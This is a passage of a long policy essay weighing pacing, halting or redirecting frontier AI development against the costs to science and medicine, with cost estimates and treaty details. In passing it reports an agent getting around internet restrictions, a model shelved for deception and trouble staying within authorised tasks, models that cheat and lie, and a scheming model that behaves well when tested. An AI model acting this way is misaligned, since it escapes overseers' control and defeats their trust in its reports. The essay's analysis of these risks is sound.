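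Anthropic wanted the delay so it could improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

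Moving staff to safeguards may slow capabilities more than the dates suggest, because those people are not inventing better training methods. It also makes the company more likely to use the extra weeks for safety.

### Support from inside the industry, and what OpenAI has done

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026. More than 1,300 of them had signed it, according to the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). They asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. This is more cautious than asking for an immediate slowdown, because the government could build the capacity and decide later whether to use it. IFP recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways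 to verify that each side follows them.

The signatories work on these systems, so they know more than most people about how quickly development is moving. Many probably have pay or shares that depend on their employers' success, so the letter is harder to dismiss as a complaint from people with nothing to lose.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Altman thinks safety is worth slower progress. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worries more about recursive self-improvement, and Amodei cites Pachocki's essay as evidence that it has begun across the industry.

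OpenAI has slowed down in practice as well. The pause that began when an agent got around its internet restrictions ran from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, since then, frontier training runs without live internet access and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company must also complete a review before its staff may use a new model, and it says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

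OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

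Neither measure seems to have harmed science much. The pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI published its large collection of mathematical results five days after it ended. Scientists who were waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra got a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But OpenAI took both measures in response to specific problems, whereas pacing would require companies to go slowly even when they had found nothing wrong in their latest tests.

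### How long the measures would delay AI

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results for two milestones: full automation of AI research, when AI systems match the best human researchers in that field, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
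|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland gives a figure of two or three days for how long Anthropic's postponement of a training run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities, but he thinks this is slightly too low.

The group gets these figures by simulating AI progress with and without each measure, including AI's effect on the speed of AI research. It repeats this under many different assumptions and reports the median delay. For the longer waiting period, it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A real law would probably cover only large improvements and so cause less delay.

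A wait gains so little time because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would let a company do research 10% faster. During a 60-day wait, the company would use the old model to do work that would have taken about 55 days with the new one, so it would lose about five days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would cost 30 days. Waiting periods therefore slow progress most when AI is accelerating most, which is also when supporters of pacing most want to slow it. Amodei compares them to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

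The training delay gains even less, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose a lot of ground to its rivals without much changing the date when someone builds a dangerous system.

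All these estimates are very uncertain. They depend partly on how fast AI is already accelerating its own development, and the best evidence on that comes from METR's review of a single company. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. That review led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to move their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Previously, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2029. They now all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it. Their forecasts could change again after another review.

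Other researchers, Gould and Bostock (2026), used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that Amodei's rule would delay superintelligence by about four months with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day wait, so his most concrete proposal falls well short of his own goal of a year or two. Their results don't independently confirm the group's figures, since any mistake in the model would affect both.

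A longer wait might come closer to delaying superintelligence by a year. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days long, and by 2.1 days when it is 60. If the delay per day of waiting didn't rise again for longer waits, a year's delay would take a wait of at least 174 days, about twice the upper end of Amodei's initial range. An agency with the power to extend the wait could go that far. The government could also gain time by blocking unsafe models under the fifth principle, but nobody can estimate how much without knowing where it would set the thresholds.

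### What two months could cost

The number of deaths that a delay would cause is roughly

days of delay × deaths per day × share of deaths that AI-driven medicine would prevent.

According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, about 150,000 people die worldwide each day, a little below Bostrom's figure. At that rate, about 9 million people would die during a two-month delay. If AI-driven medicine would have prevented 1% of those deaths, the delay would result in 90,000 additional deaths.

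Two months is the estimated delay to the automation of AI research. Advances in medicine might depend on the more capable systems that follow, so the table also gives results for 126 days, Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence.

| Share of deaths prevented | Cost of 60 days' delay | Cost of 126 days' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 lives | 19,000 lives |
| 1% | 90,000 lives | 189,000 lives |
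| 10% | 900,000 lives | 1.9 million lives |
| 50% | 4.5 million lives | 9.5 million lives |

The right share depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose AI-driven medicine prevented hardly any deaths at first and 10% of them after ten years. A two-month delay would set back every step of that improvement by two months. Over the ten years, about 900,000 lives would be lost, roughly as many as AI would save in two months at the 10% level. The low shares in the table therefore suit someone who expects AI to add little to medicine even in the long run, but are too low for someone who expects the benefits to build up slowly.

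The share should include only deaths that better models would prevent, since doctors and biologists would still have today's AI. If a drug had to wait more than two months for a place in a clinical trial anyway, the delay might do no harm.

These are large numbers, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh them. There are about 8 billion people, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by one in 90,000 would save about 90,000 lives on average. Even if AI-driven medicine would prevent half of all deaths, a two-month delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.06 percentage points. This comparison counts all deaths equally and ignores future generations. Two more months of safety work also might not reduce the risk by that much.

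The Planned Obsolescence post describes a painful version of this trade. Its author's grandparents are in their nineties, and advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. The author still wants AI to slow down, because a catastrophe would leave no chance of recovery.

Mathematics would lose much less, since a theorem that needed a later model might simply appear a few months late.

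### Objections that pacing is too weak

Häggström compares the frontier companies to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. In September he took Amodei to be suggesting that the driver slow to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85.

His estimate that the 14-day waits would gain 84 days was generous, because he assumed that all progress would stop during each wait. Gould and Bostock assumed that research would continue with older models, and estimated a gain of 37 days.

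Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 day wait unless its competitors have to do the same. In his view, people who are on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Given Amodei's remark about the narrow gap between companies, one could reply that Anthropic could fall behind its rivals during a long wait, so the world might gain very little time. But that reply assumes that nobody would follow Anthropic's example, and Amodei's wider strategy depends on others following it. He argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it.

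Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and thinks longer waiting periods are promising. But he disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. His group would therefore halt AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than adopt Amodei's safety thresholds. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities.

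Mowshowitz thinks Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful engineering will be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But that success is weak evidence that safeguards will work on systems far more capable than the people supervising them, and the case for pacing instead of stopping depends on whether they will.

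### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he asks why the competing companies should regulate themselves. In Karpf's view, Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his September essay. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale, which went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

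Anthropic now also has to answer to its new shareholders, who so far have not punished it for caution. ABC News reported that its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, though the price may have moved for other reasons. Shareholders might be less tolerant of a delay that made the company lose a major product.

Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties, and METR has no such power over Anthropic. It could discover that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before, but it could not make the company slow down.

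The November essay partly answers this objection. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and even its training or internal use. Lifland expects disputes over these decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is still poor, but he would rather have the government make them than the companies. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic's 14-day wait and its postponed training run remain voluntary, and the company can abandon either if a rival pulls ahead.

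## The case for stopping until safety is shown

Pacing mostly leaves the burden of proof with the people who are worried. Under a waiting period, for example, a company may keep building stronger models unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Supporters of a halt would reverse this, so that nobody could build much stronger general models without good evidence that they would be safe. Their argument runs as follows:

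1. Nobody yet knows how to make AI far more capable than people safe.
2. If people lost control of such a system, they could never regain it.
3. A discovery that people postpone can still be made later.
4. Developers should therefore wait for strong evidence of safety before they build more capable systems.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defend the first premise by describing how companies make models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers instead of writing rules for it to follow, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to say why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers had also failed to solve easier problems when the paper appeared in November 2025. Users could still trick models into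 producing forbidden material, and models cheated on tasks and lied. The premise requires only that nobody has a reliable method today. Amodei rejects a halt because he believes people can build AI safely, but that belief is largely a forecast about future work.

The second premise distinguishes AI from most dangerous technologies. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and engineers fix it. A superintelligent system that resisted correction might leave nobody able to try again, because it might kill people to stop them building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Many losses of control would be less serious, like the July break-in, from which OpenAI recovered. The premise covers only systems that could keep people from ever recovering, and nobody knows how capable such a system would have to be.

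Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

For science, the argument depends on weighing a delay against the risk of a permanent end. Suppose a halt postpones all new discoveries by 20 years, and people would otherwise do research for another 1,000. If every year of research is equally valuable, science loses 2% of the total. A catastrophe that ended human research would eliminate all of it, so the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. But if only the next 40 years count, which is roughly how long the average person alive today has left, the same halt eliminates half the total and must lower the risk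 by more than 50 percentage points. Both figures overstate the loss, because scientists would go on making discoveries with existing tools.

### What scientists could keep under each proposal

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a complete draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop general AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty would limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

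| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of extra training for an existing model | Banned |

A cluster of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the treaty's lowest limit on training and two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty's ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as it would allow.

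Scientists could still use existing general models, including those above the ceiling, and could train small specialised ones without approval. The treaty's technical body could exempt larger projects in areas such as medical technology. A mathematician could keep using today's best model to work on problems, but the limit on extra training might prevent a company from making that model much better at proofs.

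AI researchers would lose the most, because governments would ban research that makes general AI more capable. A limit on computing alone would soon be too loose, since better algorithms have each year been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to do negligible damage outside AI.

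Access to existing models may be less secure now than when the draft was written. The drafters wanted the halt to begin before anyone had trained AI that could automate much of AI research. They warned that after that point governments would also have to control how people run models, which would take more invasive measures. OpenAI's research staff already get several workdays of effort from AI for each day they work, so a treaty signed now might have to include such controls. Biologists and mathematicians could then face checks on what they do with models they already use.

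The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, agreement that its methods work for superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Any further development might then take place in a globally monitored project.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only if there were "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and if the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters.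 The ban would not affect today's tools, which the institute thinks could bring great gains in health and prosperity. Scientists might notice no change until a company proposed a model that came close to superintelligence. The statement leaves open who would decide whether a model was that close, and how to measure consensus.

The public seems to favour a ban. Mowshowitz noted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the statement in the organisers' own polling, while 5% supported the status quo. It is hard to tell from the poll what would persuade those who agreed to lift the ban.

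Lifland explains that the AI Futures Project hopes its proposed pause in AI research and development would buy time and show China that America was serious about negotiating. The group's own proposal, Plan A, is set out in a scenario called *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group would accept the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which it calls Plan S, and one of Plan A's authors has said that Plan S "might even be better".

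Plan A is closer to very strict pacing than to a permanent stop. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares it to an arms control deal that would give both countries time to become confident in their systems. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026). AI would still transform the economy in that decade, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. So scientists would keep getting better models after the opening pause, but more slowly.

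The group would allow dangerously capable AI only once people knew with high confidence how to build it safely. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

### What a halt could achieve

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic speaking only for himself, supports restraint but doubts that it could last for decades. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he points out that people who rule out slowing down must accept extinction if slowing down is the only way to survive.

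Carlsmith begins with an ideal world in which governments could start and end a halt whenever they chose. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, causes an existential catastrophe. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 percentage points (for people who care mainly about humanity's long-term future) and 1 percentage point (for people who care mainly about those alive now). He thinks safety research could easily achieve reductions of this size each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

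Governments could monitor chips more easily than algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI might speed up the work. He concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years.

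Those could be the most useful years for alignment research, much of which he expects AI to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the alignment problem themselves. Carlsmith expects this approach to take more than a decade, which may be longer than any halt would last.

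He also worries about how rival countries would agree to restart. Within one country, a regulator can study a company's secret methods and approve its next model, but an international regulator would employ people from competing countries. If America submitted its methods as evidence for ending the halt, it would fear that someone might pass them to a secret project in China, which could use them to break the halt.

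Partly for this reason, Carlsmith would plan from the outset how to restart. He prefers a series of checks, with a new decision at each level of capability, to one long pause followed by an unrestricted race.

### How a halt could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond the delay itself. Some are political. For instance, if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one they needed. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict when models will become dangerous, so waiting for the perfect moment risks missing it.

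**Hidden and military work.** A halt could drive development into secret laboratories or less careful countries. If it exempted national security, the work could move to the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in weapons. The draft treaty would bind governments as well as companies. According to the proposal, intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with 10,000 or more H100 chips, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Detection would also rely on whistleblowers and on interviews with researchers who have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions, and finally attempts to disrupt their projects, and those attempts could start a war.

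A country might sign an agreement and then cheat because it expected its rival to cheat. Carlsmith argues that the temptation may be weaker than it looks. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so even a selfish government could prefer to keep its promise. But both governments would have to believe numbers like these. A leader who put the risk at 1% might see much to gain from cheating.

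**Stored-up progress.** If factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms during a halt, companies could use years of progress all at once when it ended. Nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between. The draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms, but it would only track new chips, not stop factories from making them. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the supply chain, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it, partly so that people could keep using existing models. Keeping the chips would preserve scientists' access to AI, but it would also make the race faster if the treaty collapsed. Carlsmith's gradual restart would help only if the halt ended by agreement.

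Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, sees a considerable chance of this and points to bans on genetic engineering that governments may never lift. Scher and colleagues deliberately allow for a long halt, because leaders could shorten it if alignment turned out to be easy. But their voting rules would make that difficult, because the United States and China could each veto higher limits. Either could prolong a halt that benefited it, even after most scientists thought it safe to continue.

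Enforcing a halt could also make governments more totalitarian. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Carlsmith is less confident that the present course is worse. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out all secret work on algorithms would be "extremely scary", and scientists would be among the first people watched.

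These dangers are a stronger objection to a halt of decades than to one of a few years. A short halt gives secret projects less time to catch up and needs less surveillance, though it also gives safety researchers less time.

### Could anyone show that it was safe to restart?

All three proposals depend on somebody eventually showing that more capable AI would be safe. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* explains that showing an AI is safe could be much harder than making it safe. Researchers might think it 80% likely that a model isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers) and still have no good way to find out for sure.

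If regulators accepted a risk of at most 0.25%, a level the article discusses, and treated any scheming as catastrophic, they would need 99.75% confidence that a model was not scheming. To reach that level from 80%, researchers would need evidence about 100 times as likely if the model were safe as if it were scheming. Good behaviour in a test would be far weaker evidence, because a scheming model might also behave well if it detected that it was being tested.

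Carlsmith warns that demanding a very high standard of safety can be a mistake even for people who care only about survival. He assumes a 0.1% annual risk of some other catastrophe, which adds up to about 3% over 30 years. If safe superintelligence would have prevented such a catastrophe, a 30-year halt that cut AI risk from 2% to 0.25% would increase the overall danger to humanity.

The difficulty of proving safety is also a problem for people who want to continue developing AI. If researchers can't tell whether a system is safe, a company that builds it anyway takes the risk that it isn't.

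### Delays that nobody can make up

One premise of the case for stopping is that people can make postponed discoveries later. This is true in mathematics, but postponed medical discoveries come too late for patients who die during the wait. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 1.2 billion would die during a 20-year halt. The table shows how much the halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction to save more of the 8 billion people alive today than would die because of the delay.

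| Share of deaths that more advanced AI would have prevented | Lives lost to a 20-year halt | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 million | 1.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 600 million | 7.5 percentage points |
| 100% | 1.2 billion | 15 percentage points |

If the risk of extinction is 10% and the halt would remove all of it, the halt saves lives in the first two cases but not in the third. So it isn't enough to say, as Scher and colleagues do, that a 10% risk is unacceptable. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt, and counting the very long lives that Bostrom hopes for would weaken it.

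The loss of life would also depend on the treaty's exemptions. If the treaty exempted specialised medical AI, and that AI could find most of the same treatments, halting stronger general models would lead to far fewer deaths.

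## The case for redirecting AI towards science instead of greater autonomy

Exemptions for fields such as medicine are a small part of the draft treaty, but some people would make them the basis of the whole policy. They would restrict only the kinds of AI that threaten human control and keep improving the kinds that help researchers. If that is possible, society can avoid most of the conflict between safety and science.

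Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made this case in September 2026. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from using AI to improve AI, including AI research, chip design and the programming that supports them. A model that proves a conjecture or predicts how a protein folds does none of this, so he considers almost all scientific use safe.

Millidge also argues that companies choose which abilities their models gain. Models improve most at tasks for which developers have bought data and built training environments (practice tasks that a computer can score). Data and environments cost money, so a company that builds environments for AI research has less to spend on chemistry. The leading companies now put enormous resources into automating AI research and long programming tasks. Millidge expects that if governments banned only that work, money, staff and chips would move to fields such as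 biology, materials and mathematics. Science might then advance faster than it did before the ban.

Suppose a company uses 40% of its computing power to improve AI and 2% to do science. If a ban freed the 40% and a tenth of that went to science, science would get 6%, three times as much as before.

Millidge accepts that this advantage would fade, because general models would improve more slowly without self-improvement. If better AI doubled what scientists got from each chip every year without the ban, science in the example would move faster under the ban for about 19 months and more slowly after that. Progress in specialised models would extend those 19 months, as would a shortage of chips without the ban, since Millidge expects AI companies would then outbid everyone else for computing.

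By June 2026, Anthropic had also singled out self-improvement as a possible reason for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

### Other ways to draw the line

In 2002, Bostrom proposed a broader principle, differential technological development. He argued that society should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers. In biology, he would speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay the means of biological attack. EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues have since examined the idea at greater length in *Differential technology development*, citing advanced AI and biotechnology among the risks it could help manage.

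People can agree on the principle and still disagree about which technologies it favours. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help people manage other threats. Someone who wants to develop it quickly could therefore appeal to the same principle as someone who wants to ban it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), who heads the Future of Life Institute, sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (doing the work well). He would stop anyone from building systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three, because they could replace people entirely. He would allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three and stays under human control. AlphaGo, for example, is extremely capable but can only play Go.

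Systems with two of the properties would need more care. If a tool acts by itself, Aguirre wants its developer to state how likely it is to fail and justify the figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, he suggests that developers might eventually prove mathematically that people can always shut a system down. When he wrote, such proofs worked only for short programs and simple properties. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer without more autonomous AI and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks human scientists with powerful tools should try first.

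In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. They propose that developers instead train a "Scientist AI", which would be intelligent but have no goals, and could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

One part of the system would generate theories to explain the data and weight them as follows:

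weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

A theory that takes ten more bits to state than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, so it needs much stronger evidence. A second part of the system would answer questions by averaging over the theories. If two equally weighted theories put the chance that a drug is toxic at 90% and 10%, the answer would be 50%. Many current models would in effect pick one theory and give its answer with high confidence. The system could also suggest the experiment most likely to show which theory is right, and people would run it and add the result to the data.

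Current chatbots learn to imitate people and then to win their approval, and Bengio thinks both stages can produce goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI would instead learn to treat a sentence in a book as evidence that someone made a claim, which may be false. Its developers would never reward it for what happened in the world after it answered. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To do serious harm, the system would have to understate dangers consistently across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do so.

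The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the system. Building such an agent could be as simple as asking the system what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, explains that LawZero is itself now researching how to extend the system to agents.

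Scientists can't use Scientist AI yet. Bengio and colleagues have set out requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but they haven't published a finished method for it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used to check the actions of other AI systems and block harmful ones. An online critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, expects Scientist AI to have the same alignment failures as agents.

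The table shows what each approach would restrict and how it would probably apply to an AI system that runs its own drug experiments with laboratory robots.

| Approach | What it would restrict | The drug-testing system |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Technologies that add more danger than protection | Allowed if it helps defence more than attack |
| Millidge's selective ban | AI that improves AI | Allowed |
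| Aguirre's Tool AI | AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent | Allowed if it is narrow and its developer can guarantee its limits |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Goals and the means to act | People would normally run the experiments, though a narrow agent might be safe enough with another AI checking it |

### A biology model with a frontier-sized budget

Millidge imagines a developer spending the whole computing and data budget of a current frontier model on biology. He guesses that the resulting model would be 10 to 100 times better at biology than a general model with the same budget. He offers no experiment or calculation to support this, and it is unclear what "100 times better" would mean for a task such as predicting a drug's side effects.

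His range is easier to understand as an amount of training. If biology makes up 10% of a general model's training, a specialised model could get 10 times as much biology training for the same money, or 100 times as much if biology makes up 1%. The improvement in useful ability would probably be much smaller, because each doubling of training tends to help less than the last, and because a general model's knowledge of chemistry and statistics also helps it with biology.

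The developer might also run out of data. Bengio and colleagues point out that all the world's scientific publications contain little data compared with what language models learn from. The developer would have to add gene sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, and scientists would first have to make many of those measurements.

With enough good data, a specialised biology model might predict how a drug would affect a cell, suggest which proteins to target and propose experiments. Specialised models have already advanced biology and drug discovery, most famously by predicting how proteins fold. But the biology model could not work out facts that depended on measurements nobody had made, and any drugs it helped find would still need clinical trials. It might also be poor at general tasks, such as writing software for an unusual analysis, so a biologist could use an existing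 general model for those. Aguirre favours combining separate systems in this way because people can follow what each part does.

Such a model seems unlikely to escape human control, but people could misuse it. Knowledge of how viruses infect cells can help someone design a vaccine or a deadlier virus. Bengio and colleagues warn that even a Scientist AI without goals could help people make biological weapons. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the power AI gives people matters more than whether it obeys them. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate. Nielsen's own examples include scientists who accidentally made a mousepox virus deadly.

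Millidge accepts that people could use a biology model to make terrible viruses. He replies that search engines also made dangerous knowledge easier to find, and that existing laws and institutions can probably handle this kind of risk. But a search engine finds what someone has already published, whereas the biology model would be meant to discover things nobody knows. If specialising made it 10 to 100 times better at biology, it would probably be much better at dangerous biology too.

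The developer would therefore need to check who used the model and keep its weights secret, since people can usually remove the safeguards from a published model. Aguirre supports limits on access in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. These limits would slow some honest research, especially in small laboratories that could not easily meet the security rules.

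### Do skills stay in one field?

Millidge assumes that training in one field does little for a model's abilities in others. On that assumption, a biology model would gain a lot from specialising and would be unlikely to learn how to improve AI. If he is wrong, the model would gain less and might also acquire dangerous skills.

The models that predict protein folding can't write a computer program, so they can't improve AI. But Astra, which solved the ten old mathematical problems, is a general-purpose model that may also be dangerously good at hacking. A specialised theorem prover might be safer if it could do the same mathematics without learning to pursue other long and difficult tasks.

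Millidge would also restrict training that teaches models to plan strategically over long periods, since an AI system could use that skill to take power. But a scientist running a two-year project needs to plan ahead too, so this part of the ban might hold back AI that could manage whole research projects.

In machine learning, the same system can automate science and improve AI. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that comes up with research ideas, tests them and writes papers. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A ban on AI that does AI research would cover that work, even though a similar system might be harmless and useful in chemistry.

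### Could regulators tell science from self-improvement?

Millidge concedes that his ban would be harder to enforce than a simple halt. Inspectors can enforce a halt by looking for large collections of chips, but to enforce his ban they would also have to monitor the data and training environments in every large training run. A company could include AI research tasks by claiming that they made its model better at biology. The claim might be true, but the company would still have a model that could improve AI.

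Politicians and campaigners are already calling for selective limits. US congressman Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, wanted people to pressure companies straight away (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*).

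A criminal law would need a precise definition of self-improvement, which is hard to write. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term refers to. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its software. METR later estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI help with programming accounted for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Scientists need programming help too, and a model that writes good software for analysing genes can probably write good software for training AI.

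Regulators may therefore find it easier to control what companies do with a model than what the model can do. Only a few companies build frontier models, and evaluators embedded in them could check whether their AI agents were working on the next model. But outsiders might have to trust the evaluators' findings without seeing the evidence. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from METR's published report because it might have helped competitors.

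Aguirre would rely more on limits that don't require officials to judge a company's purpose. He would cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems pay for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers had been careful. Developers of more limited tools would have some protection from this liability, so companies would have a financial reason to build such tools.

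A strict cap would block the frontier-sized biology model unless the law made an exception. If it did, officials would have to examine the data for a few exempted projects, which is much easier than examining every large training run. Millidge thinks specialisation would bring large gains even within a cap, so many scientific models might not need an exception.

### Would companies spend the money on science?

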